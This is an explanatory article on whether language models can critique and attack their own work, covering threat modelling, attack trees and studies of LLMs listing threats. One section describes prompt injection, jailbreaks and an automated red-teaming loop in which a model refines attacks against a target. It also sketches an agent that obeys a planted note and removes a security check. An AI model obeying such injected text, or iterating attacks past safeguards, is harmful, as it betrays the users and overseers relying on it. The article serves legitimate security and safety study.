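# Can language models be trained to reason adversarially about their own outputs?

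## What does it mean for a language model to attack its own work?

Adversarial reasoning is the search for ways an opponent with stated goals and means could make a piece of work fail. Security analysts do it when they read a colleague's code and ask what a thief could do with it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also attempt it on its own work, such as an answer it gave, a program it wrote, or an action it took on someone's computer. Models write a great deal of software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a model that reliably found the flaws in its own work could fix many of them before an outsider discovered them. Studies in this area are hard to compare, partly because "self-critique" covers several abilities and "self" has more than one meaning.

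### How a model writes, and what it has in view

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. Because of the randomness, the same request can produce sound code on one run and faulty code on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent outputs for identical inputs among the weaknesses of current systems.

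Developers shape those probabilities in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) whenever it makes mistakes. Post-training refines the model further, often through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The reward can be based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In symbols, if a model with weights θ answers a prompt x with output y, the goal is to find the θ that maximizes the average reward, E[r(x, y)].

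Everything then hangs on r. A developer who rewards correct verdicts trains something different from one who rewards working attacks, and a developer who pays out for every reported flaw will make invented flaws more probable along with real ones. (In self-play, the reward depends on an opponent that is itself in training.)

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while the text it works from changes. A session is one continuous conversation or run, including everything the model has seen and written in it. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can open files or run commands as well as write. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, says that sessions are independent and that each starts with a fresh context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account. As the agent works, this window fills with instructions, file contents, command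 results and, according to other Anthropic documentation, the model's own earlier responses.

Sessions are not completely separate, because saved notes and standing project instructions carry over into new ones. Within a long session, some early detail is lost when the software condenses the conversation into a summary. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, which normally starts with its own empty context window and reports back.

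### Judging, diagnosing and exploiting

Consider a web service where people store private files. A model has written this function for it, much like an example that the security company Fluid Attacks publishes:

```
def download_file(request, file_id):
    file = find_file(file_id)
    return send(file.content)
```

The function takes a file number, finds the file and sends it. The request identifies the logged-in user, but the function never checks whether that user owns the file. Anyone with an account can therefore get any file whose number they know. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this flaw and rates its likelihood of exploitation as high.

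Judging means deciding whether the function is sound. It isn't, but a reviewer can reject it for a bad reason, such as the lack of a message for missing files. A bare yes or no would not reveal the mistake.

Diagnosing means saying where and why the function fails. Here the fault lies between the second and third lines. The user controls the file number, and the code lets anyone who supplies a number see the matching record. A correct diagnosis also points to the repair, which is to check on every access that the user may see the record. The flaw is easy to overlook because each line works as intended. MITRE gives the example of an invoice search whose programmer had properly guarded against SQL injection, a different and better-known attack that inserts database commands through a form. The interface listed only the user's own invoices, so the programmer never considered that a request might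 name someone else's. A reviewer who checked only for dangerous-looking commands could approve that code.

Exploiting a flaw means constructing an input or action that uses it to cause harm. An ordinary user can exploit this function just by requesting the number of somebody else's file. If the service numbers its files in sequence, the user can guess the number, and MITRE records a case of an educational application where attackers could guess file IDs. If the numbers are long and random, the attacker must first learn one, so the exploit takes several steps, which security analysts often draw as an attack tree. Exploiting the flaw therefore requires knowledge about the surrounding system that the three lines do not contain. Even deciding whether the code is vulnerable requires some of that knowledge, since the same code would be harmless on a public archive. Analysts set out this context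 in a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what that opponent can see and do.

Sensing, locating and exploiting a flaw are separate abilities. A reviewer may sense that something is wrong but fail to locate it, or locate it but not know how to exploit it. A crude script that requests every number from one upwards will exploit the function without diagnosing the flaw.

Some papers make only part of this division. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) says researchers use "critique" loosely, and defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Self-critique is then a model's assessment of its own outputs. This definition of critique covers judging and diagnosing but not exploiting.

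An earlier paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), separated a model's abilities to generate an answer, judge it and critique it, and proposed a way to measure all three on one scale. The baseline is the average quality of the model's answers. The model then writes N answers, from which one is selected in two ways: by taking the answer a judging model rates best, and by taking the answer that draws the least severe critique. If the judge's selection is better than the average, the model can recognise quality that it does not reliably produce. If selection by critique does worse than selection by the judge, the judge's ratings reflected some faults that the critiques did not state. The paper adds that a human who checks which critiques are valid is doing part of the task, since a model on its own must also be able to tell its good critiques from its bad ones.

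*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* gives the argument that a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced the flawed output. If so, it should be nearly impossible for a model to find flaws in its own work. The argument has some force when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since a model that has never encountered the idea of an ownership check will neither write one nor notice that one is missing. But it also assumes that writing draws on everything that checking does, and the way models produce text gives reason to doubt that. A model writing a download function commits to the first line before the last one exists, in response to a request that mentions only downloading. When it reviews the function, it can see the finished code and consider a different question, such as who can call it. Only experiments can settle how much this review actually helps.

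### Attacks on the work and attacks on the model

The download function is something the model wrote, and someone can attack it without communicating with the model. The other possible target is how the model behaves when someone tries to manipulate it.

Two kinds of manipulation recur in the research. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction from a source without authority, often hidden in content the model reads, that tries to redirect it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces hidden injections to the basic fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. When an assistant summarises an email, for example, it receives both the email and the command to summarise it as text. The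 taxonomy calls an injection direct when the user types it and indirect when a third party plants it in a web page, message or file. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

An attack on the model can also damage its work. Suppose an agent maintains the file service, and an outsider has slipped a note into the project's files telling the agent to remove an ownership check. If the agent complies, the injection has caused the flaw in the function. A reviewer that later reads the same files will see the same note.

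Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In automated red teaming, a model plays the attacker, usually in a loop. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) breaks that loop into parts that correspond closely to judging, diagnosing and exploiting. On a task q, an attempt x produces a record τ of everything the target did. A judge returns y = J(q, τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. After a failure, a critic reads the record and writes a criticism, c = C(τ), identifying the instruction, constraint or decision that stopped the attack. A proposer then writes the next attempt, x′ = P(x, c).

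Researchers can also use the loop to test a diagnosis by keeping the proposer the same, changing the critic, and checking whether the next attacks succeed more often. A criticism can sound shrewd without making the attacks more successful. When the target is the model's own behaviour, the critic has to explain why an attack failed, and the proposer has to write one that might succeed. The model's safety training may lead it to refuse to write that attack.

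### Two meanings of "own"

A model's own work can mean anything the same model wrote, in any session, or only what it wrote earlier in the current session. Suppose a coding agent writes the download function and its user asks for a review. If the agent starts a subagent that runs on the same model and sees only the file, the reviewer has the same weights as the author and probably many of the same gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't have the conversation history. If the agent reviews the function itself, it still has the whole conversation in its context, including the reasons for each choice and perhaps a statement that the job is done.

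A model could plausibly critique its work better either with the session's history or without it. The history may contain evidence needed for a diagnosis, such as an error message or an odd requirement from the user, but it may also bias the verdict towards what the model has already written. Kang and colleagues use "self-criticism" for criticism from the session that made the attempt, and their external critic is the same model in a separate session. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* uses "self" to mean the model, not the session. A finding about self-critique in one sense may not apply to the other.

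*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy evaluation, in which a model assesses something it has just generated, from off-policy evaluation, in which it assesses a fixed example supplied from elsewhere. The source of the material and the way the conversation presents it can vary separately. An experimenter can paste another model's code into the transcript as though the model under test had written it, or show that model's real output in a new session as someone else's. Fixed examples let experimenters test every model on the same material. But a deployed agent that checks its own work is always evaluating on-policy, so good results on fixed examples don't establish how well it will do that.

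### Occasional success and reliability

The usual yardstick for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads, since researchers count goals met and not attempts that worked. One study may allow a single try per goal, and another may count a goal as met if any of several hundred tries succeeds. If one try works with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of K tries works with probability

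1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a one in a hundred chance of success (p) and there are 392 tries (K), a number taken from a published comparison, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The same weakness therefore looks negligible when scored on a single try and nearly total when scored on whether any of the 392 succeeds.

Errors by the judge also distort the measured rate. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, and the true rate is 5%, the expected measured rate is 14%.

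Tidmarsh (2026) observes in *What Is an Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)?*, a primer on the download flaw, that attackers often need only one vulnerability, so a reviewer can fail by missing just one. A reviewer that catches each flaw with probability 0.9 will catch all of twenty independent flaws only about 12% of the time. An impressive example of a model finding a subtle hole in its own code is therefore weak evidence that it can review its work reliably. A useful reviewer would find most of the exploitable flaws in ordinary work, at a known cost and without too many false alarms.

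Repeating the review doesn't solve this by itself, because somebody still has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. Suppose one pass finds a given flaw 30% of the time and raises a false alarm on sound code 20% of the time. If the passes are independent, ten of them have a 97% chance of finding the flaw at least once and an 89% chance of raising at least one false alarm on sound code. Passes by one model are unlikely to be independent, though, since a gap in its knowledge affects all of them.

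A working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, as when one test account fetches another account's private file. This is the best defensive reason for wanting a model that can exploit flaws as well as name them. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that no flaw exists. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and that a result describes a system only at the moment of the test.

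## What do threat modelling and attack trees demand of a reasoner?

A working exploit settles one suspicion at a time, so an analyst also needs a way to decide what to suspect, usually threat modelling. The analyst describes a system, considers who might attack it and how, and plans defences. Most of this needs only a design, so it can start before any code exists. In a report for the Dutch national cyber security centre, Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) describe companies starting security work earlier, while they analyse requirements and choose an architecture.

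Adam Shostack, who led threat modelling work at Microsoft, condensed the procedure into four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

### What are we working on?

The analyst begins by drawing the system, usually as a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it, the external entities (such as users) that send or receive it, and the flows between them. Trust boundaries mark where data passes between parts with different levels of privilege.

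A small diagram of the file service with the faulty download function would contain eight elements: the user's browser, the web application, a file store, an account database, the request, the reply and the application's links to the two stores. A trust boundary separates the browser from the application, because the user controls everything on the browser's side, including the file number in a link.

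The analyst also names what needs protection and from whom. Customers of the file service want their files to stay private, unaltered and available. The opponent might be another customer with an ordinary account, a stranger without one, or an employee who can open the file store directly. The missing ownership check helps the other customer but gives the employee no new access. Schneier (1999) argues in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning until someone answers questions such as "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

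The analyst should also record assumptions. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that assumptions determine which threats apply later on. For example, if an analyst assumes that the service encrypts its connections, simple eavesdropping drops off the list and attacks on the encryption replace it.

### What can go wrong?

Many analysts answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. *TRACE* (2026), a paper that surveys threat modelling methods, pairs each type with the security property that it violates. In the file service, the six might look like this:

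| Threat type | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker uses a stolen login cookie to pass as a file's owner. |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker alters a contract that another customer has stored. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes a shared file and denies it, and the service has no log to settle the matter. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A user changes the number in a link and receives someone else's file. |
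| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker fills the storage with junk, so nobody else can upload. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. |

(A login cookie is data that the browser sends with each request and the service accepts as proof of an earlier login.) The types overlap. The download flaw discloses information but is caused by a failure of authorisation, so two competent analysts could file it under different letters.

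STRIDE includes a table matching threat types to parts of the diagram. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues describe, the analyst checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation, data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six threat types. Even the small diagram of the file service yields 26 combinations: two for the browser, six for the application, six for the two stores and twelve for the four flows. Each combination can contain several concrete threats.

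Going through the diagram element by element is systematic, but it can miss threats that arise only from interactions between components. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes this limitation of STRIDE, while reporting that it worked well on the individual components of a test system for power-grid measurement. The download flaw is close to being such a threat, because the file store and the login system each work correctly but nothing connects them. A variant, STRIDE per interaction, has the analyst examine pairs of communicating elements instead.

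A long list of threats is of little use until someone ranks it, usually by estimated damage and likelihood. STRIDE doesn't include a way to rank threats. Its companion rating system, DREAD, fell out of favour because its scores were too subjective, according to *TRACE*. *TRACE* also states that STRIDE's categories carry no information about who the attacker is. An analyst can therefore fill in all six categories without considering the attacker.

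### What are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

For each threat worth addressing, the analyst chooses a defence and records the residual risk, which is the danger the owner decides to accept. In the file service, an ownership check on every access counters the changed file number. Shorter login sessions give a thief less time to use a stolen cookie, though they don't prevent the theft. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* requires this step because nobody can act on a bare list of threats.

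Checking the result means comparing the diagram with the system as built, looking for gaps in the list, and testing the defences. After adding the ownership check, a developer can repeat the exploit with two test accounts. The exploit should fail through every route to the file, including old or forgotten ones.

### Attack trees

STRIDE gives the analyst a list, but doesn't show how steps combine into an attack or which attack is easiest. An attack tree shows both for one goal at a time. Schneier, who popularised the method in a magazine article for programmers, used the example of opening a safe. That goal is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one is enough, so the root is an OR node. To overhear the combination, an attacker must both listen in on the owner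 and get the owner to say it aloud, so that step is an AND node.

The analyst divides each goal into smaller ones until the steps at the bottom (the leaves) are simple enough to estimate, then uses those estimates to calculate values up the tree. The cost of an OR node is the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker can choose any of them. The cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs, since the attacker needs them all.

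A small tree for the file service, with costs in hours of the attacker's work, looks like this:

```
Read another customer's private file (OR)
├── Change the file number in the link             1 hour
└── Use the owner's login (AND)
    ├── Steal the owner's login cookie            20 hours
    └── Use the cookie before it expires           1 hour
```

The second branch takes 20 + 1 = 21 hours, so the fastest attack takes min(1, 21) = 1 hour. An ownership check closes the first branch. The fastest remaining attack is then the stolen cookie, which takes 21 hours.

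The estimate of one hour depends on file numbers running in sequence. If the service used long random numbers, the first branch would become an AND node, because the attacker would have to learn the number and then request the file. If learning a number took ten hours, that branch would take 11 hours.

The value of a defence is limited by the attacker's next-best option. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the cost of the bribe rises to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs instead.

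The right numbers depend on the attacker. Schneier points out that attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. Organised criminals may risk prison, for example, while bored graduate students will probably not resort to bribery. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book about server security, adds that money is a natural measure when the attacker has to hire help, but time may be more useful when the attacker is skilled and works alone. The hours in the file-service tree suit this second kind of attacker.

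Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree showed many ways to read a message without breaking the encryption, such as recording the recipient's keystrokes. PGP users worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough, but a longer key would not prevent these attacks.

### What a tree means, and when the arithmetic is valid

Two analysts can draw different trees for the same attacks. If the least time needed for an attack were 21 hours in one tree and 30 in the other, the number would be useless. Schneier's article did not resolve this problem. In 2005, *Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, resolved it by giving the trees an exact meaning.

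They define an attack as a collection of basic steps, in which a step may occur more than once, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all attacks that it allows. They build this set from the bottom up:

- A leaf n allows a single attack, which consists of the step n.
- An OR node allows every attack that any of its children allows.
- An AND node allows every attack formed by taking one attack from each child and merging their steps.

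The file-service tree therefore represents the set of attacks {{change number}, {steal cookie, use cookie}}. If the attacker had two ways to steal the cookie, the AND node would produce two attacks, one for each. Two trees are equivalent if they produce the same set, even if their branches are arranged differently.

This gives a test for any rule that passes values up a tree. For cheapest cost, the rules are "minimum" at OR nodes and "sum" at AND nodes, and they satisfy

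x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z).

The left side is the cost of step x followed by a choice between y and z. The right side is the cost of the cheaper of the two complete attacks, x with y or x with z. The two sides are always equal, so equivalent trees give the same cost. Mauw and Oostdijk show that other pairs of rules also have this property. With "minimum" and "maximum", for example, the value at the root is the lowest skill level that suffices for some attack.

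Some plausible rules for attack trees give wrong answers. Suppose the owner wants to know what it costs to block every attack. Blocking one attack only requires preventing its cheapest-to-prevent step, which suggests taking the minimum at AND nodes. All the alternatives need blocking, which suggests taking the sum at OR nodes. Suppose an attack needs step A together with either B or C, where preventing A costs 5 and preventing B or C costs 4 each. The rules give min(5, 4 + 4) = 5 for that tree, but min(5, 4) + min(5, 4) = 8 when the same two attacks are written out separately. The right answer is 5, because preventing A once stops both. A reasoner who applied the rules mechanically could overestimate the cost by 60% without any arithmetic mistake.

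Mantel and Probst (2019) recount that researchers criticised attack trees as ambiguous, and consider the criticism unjustified now that formal definitions exist. However, Mauw and Oostdijk's definition treats an attack as an unordered collection, so it doesn't record that the thief must steal the cookie before using it, or that the cookie expires. If the service ended every session after ten minutes and the thief needed an hour to use the cookie, the attack would fail, yet the tree would still put the attack at 21 hours. An analyst has to notice such conditions separately.

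### Putting the defences into the tree

An ordinary attack tree has no place for a defence, so the analyst must delete or reprice a branch by hand, as with the ownership check above. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy et al., 2012) adds nodes for defences. A defence can counter an attack, another attack can counter that defence, and so on. In one example, attackers guess a data centre's passwords by trying dictionary words, so the centre requires complicated ones. Employees then write these on notes that an intruder can find, or reuse them on other accounts that may be easier to break into. The example also includes a security guard who protects the building but carries its keys, which makes the guard worth bribing or robbing.

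To calculate the attacker's minimum cost, Kordy and colleagues give each defensive action an infinite value, since the attacker cannot carry it out. Beating a countered attack then costs the attack itself plus the cheapest way around the defence. If there is no way around the ownership check, the first branch of the file-service tree costs 1 + ∞, and the whole tree costs

min(1 + ∞, 20 + 1) = 21 hours.

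Suppose the developers left an old download address in place that skips the check, and an attacker would need six hours to find it. The first branch then takes 1 + min(∞, 6) = 7 hours, so the defence has increased the time needed for the fastest attack from 1 hour to 7. A reasoner who stops at "add an ownership check" misses this. Using an infinite value means claiming that there is no way around the defence, and that claim needs as much scrutiny as any other estimate.

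Numbers like these are valid only for the question they were calculated to answer. "What does the attack cost?" could refer to the attacker's expenses, the defender's losses or the price of prevention, and each is calculated by different rules. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, show how to phrase such questions so that each has a single answer. More recently, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) notes that analyses still assign values only to the attacker's actions, and adds the defender's costs. The result is a list of the best available trade-offs, where the defender cannot make attacks more expensive without spending more.

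### How well do people do this?

Scandariato and colleagues were the first to measure the results of STRIDE, in a study of 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had attended lectures on STRIDE and could consult its catalogue of typical threats. Two experts marked the reports independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

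The study used two standard measures. Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team reported. If TP is the number of valid threats reported, FP the number of invalid ones and FN the number missed, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81, so most of the reported threats were valid, but average recall was 0.36, so teams missed almost two thirds of the threats. Teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

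Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of 55 threats but also reported 15 false ones, the most of any team. Another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that everyone missed and found none; their impression was that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and many didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, which suggests that the others had stopped too soon.

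In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31, and the rate was 0.5 valid threats per hour. There were only four teams and one expert marking the reports, so the decline could be due to chance, but recall was low again.

These students also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, and the later ones were better. At first the teams assumed that some form of login existed, although the assignment had asked them to specify it. They also didn't consider that someone might use the system's ordinary functions to get around its access rules, as happens with the download flaw. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. The teams had spent many more hours with the system by then, so STRIDE may not account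 for all of the improvement.

Later experiments compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction. In the first, 110 students worked in teams on a home monitoring system. Recall was 0.62 for the per-element teams and 0.49 for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference, and precision was about 0.6 for both. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, and about half the time. Precision was 0.40 per element and 0.43 per interaction, and the rates of finding valid threats were 2.5 and 3.57 per hour. Neither difference was significant, but a further test didn't show that the variants perform equally well either. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

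Part of that low precision comes from the marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the team omitted its description or filed it under the wrong letter, and one team made 63 such errors and found 7 valid threats. Precision is therefore hard to compare across studies, even when they use the same method.

The order of work also seems to matter. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compares STRIDE, in which analysts rank threats at the end, with a variant in which they consider risk from the start. A longer account by Tuma and colleagues covers 15 industry participants at two automotive organisations, with one team per method in each. Both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the risk-first teams identified twice as many high-priority ones. Those teams also wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each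 would work, while the STRIDE teams found more threats of medium and low priority. Security expertise had only a small effect. Four teams are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense because people who start with the most harmful outcomes spend their time on them.

There is otherwise little evidence about professionals. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) observe in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies have looked at how organisations apply threat modelling. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment on judging whether listed threats are real, notes that earlier studies had not examined how to support people in that task. The recall of 0.36 comes from trained students with a checklist, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the best that people can do.

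### Criteria for judging a model

Threat modelling and attack trees first require a reasoner, whether a person or a language model, to specify the opponent. The claim "a customer with an ordinary account can read any file whose number they know" identifies the attacker, their access and what they gain, unlike "this code may be insecure". When the target is an agent's own behaviour, the opponent might be someone who can only place text on a web page that the agent will read. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) grades students along similar lines. Beginners recognise that a threat exists, intermediate students identify the property it violates, and advanced students name the specific attacker and rank the threat's importance.

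The students did worst on breadth of coverage. A test has to measure both recall and precision, because a model can raise recall by listing everything that STRIDE could suggest. For the diagrams in the study by Scandariato and colleagues, which had 14 elements on average, exhaustive analysis would have produced 214 threats.

A valid decomposition is easier to check. At an OR node, each child must achieve the parent goal by itself. At an AND node, the children together must achieve it, and leaving out any one must make the attack fail. Unnecessary steps inflate an attack's estimated cost, and missing steps reduce it. Timing and order need a separate check, as in the expiring cookie example. Once the structure is sound, the model should rank attacks by cost or likelihood for the opponent it named, and update the ranking when the opponent or the defences change.

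Finally, someone has to confirm that the attack works. Many of the false threats in the students' reports came with scenarios too vague for the experts to assess. If a model cannot produce a working exploit, it should at least describe the attack specifically enough for someone else to try it.

None of this can prove that the list of attacks is complete. Schneier advises extending the tree, giving it to someone else, and repeating this for months if necessary, and he accepts that an attack may still be missing. Because an OR node takes the minimum, an alternative that nobody thought of can make the true figure lower than the calculated one, but never higher. The 21 hours for the repaired file service is therefore an upper bound, provided the estimates for each step are right.

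Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) report in *ThreMoLIA* that the field has no agreed benchmark for threat models and no established measure of their quality, so anyone testing a language model needs a reference list that they or other experts have written. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the STRIDE catalogue. Under that rule, a language model would lose marks for finding a real attack that was missing from the catalogue.

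## How well do language models carry out threat modelling?

In studies published in 2025 and 2026, language models were good at naming the broad kinds of threat a system faces but much weaker at identifying specific weaknesses. The models analysed systems that other people had designed. In some studies, the model labelled a threat that an expert had already found. In others, it was given a design and had to list the threats itself, or it had to break an attacker's goal down into an attack tree. Success at labelling is weak evidence of ability at the other tasks, because in labelling someone else has already found the threat.

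### Labelling a known threat

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. A threat can belong to several categories, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers took the reference answers from their own earlier work and warn that these "may not be unique".

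The models averaged 63% accuracy when they had only the question, and 71% when they also had worked examples and internet search. No model averaged more than 72%. The correct answer is "no" for 22 of the 36 questions, so always answering "no" would score 61%.

Part of the improvement may come from copying the examples in the prompt. In one of the threats, an attacker makes the network fall back on weaker security. With the examples and no internet search, all five models labelled this threat perfectly, but one of the examples was a very similar attack with the same labels.

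The models often labelled only a threat's immediate effect. For eavesdropping on a link inside the network, for example, nearly all chose only information disclosure. The reference answer also includes spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper on an unprotected link may go on to do both.

The models also disagreed with the reference about the impersonation of a network component, which all five labelled as spoofing, whatever the prompt. The reference lists only information disclosure, because it describes the threat from the viewpoint of the user whose data leaks. But spoofing ordinarily means impersonation, so the models were arguably right.

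A follow-up used the same six threats to test whether size or specialist training helps. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, compared eight small models from the Llama family, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Four were general-purpose models, three had extra training on telecommunications and one had extra training on cybersecurity. The researchers varied the prompt, its format and the randomness of the output, which gave 52 configurations, and they checked every output by hand. Their main score combines precision and recall into a single number, F1, and reduces it for unusable answers:

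penalised F1 = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − share of invalid outputs).

Invalid outputs included blank replies, computer code, invented categories and explanations that contradicted the label.

Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, achieved the best score, 68.75%, when given worked examples. It found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones. The cybersecurity model, built on the same Llama version, reached 64.71% at best. Larger models generally scored higher with randomness switched off. The two groups of 8-billion-weight models averaged 55% and 50%, although the 3-billion group averaged 36%, slightly below the 1-billion group's 39%.

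A script that answered "yes" to everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 14/36, for an F1 of 56%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat that, and all 8 used 8-billion-parameter models given examples. The models also had more help than in the earlier study, because the prompt described each threat, and the description of eavesdropping mentioned that it could lead to spoofing and tampering. None of the models expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, and one cited a standard that the researchers could not find.

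Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that neither size nor specialist training is enough for reliable threat modelling. Their results support this for small models, but don't show how well much larger models would do. The test is also very small, with only six threats, and a single changed answer moves accuracy by almost three percentage points.

### Listing the threats to a design

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) sets a task much closer to an analyst's job. Six language models received the code that defines a system on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and wrote a threat model for it. Pairs of security engineers wrote the reference threat models for the test's 100 designs, and the dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. The main score is recall against these references, calculated separately for several catalogues.

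| Catalogue | Best recall |
|---|---|
| STRIDE (six threat types) | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 (ten broad kinds of security risk) | 90.0% |
| ATT&CK (MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques) | 49.9% |
| CWE (MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses) | 39.1% |

GPT-4.1 produced all four results when given three worked examples and a diagram of the system written as code. Recall falls as the catalogue gets more detailed. A model could score 100% on STRIDE by listing all six threat types for every design, because the study did not count false alarms. Guessing works far less well with the hundreds of entries in CWE. The 39.1% may slightly understate GPT-4.1's performance, since two experts could file the same flaw under neighbouring entries. But GPT-4.1 also named only 56% of the AWS services that appear in the reference threat models, so it often missed a threat's location as well as its type.

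These figures aren't comparable to the recall of 0.36 for students using STRIDE, because the students had to find specific threats to specific parts of a diagram.

Extra material in the prompt did not always help. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the test, had a STRIDE recall of 57.6% with the diagram alone and 19.6% with examples added. On the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack warns that wording changes that mean nothing to a person can dramatically alter a model's behaviour. He is sceptical of threat modelling by chatbot, and argues that anyone who builds a tool for it must also build tests, which is expensive. He estimates that *ACSE-Eval* took a person-year or more.

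*ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) breaks threat modelling into smaller questions. Its system analyses applications that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. It collects each application's configuration and security scan results, then prompts a language model, Mistral NeMo, to identify what each component does, what an attacker might want from it, and which techniques from a Microsoft catalogue would apply.

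They tested it on Kubernetes Goat, an application made deliberately insecure for practice. Its tutorial uses 30 attack techniques, and the system found 29 of them, or 97% (the paper reports 93%). However, it listed 449 techniques in total, counted separately for each pair of component types, and the researchers did not measure how many were wrong. The tutorial is also public, so Mistral NeMo may have been trained on it.

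Two models rated how well the system's descriptions of the techniques matched the tutorial, giving an average of 6.62 out of 10. One of the raters, Mistral NeMo, had written the descriptions. In a small calibration test, a correct description in slightly different words scored 7.13 and a description of an unrelated technique scored 3.0.

Counting a model's false alarms requires a complete list of real threats, and lists made by people have gaps. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a model extracted attacks and defences for a type of mobile network, and 125 of its items were missing from the human annotators' list. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) explores replacing the expert's "golden standard model" with software that has known flaws. Those flaws certainly exist, but the software may also contain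 unrecorded ones.

### Building attack trees

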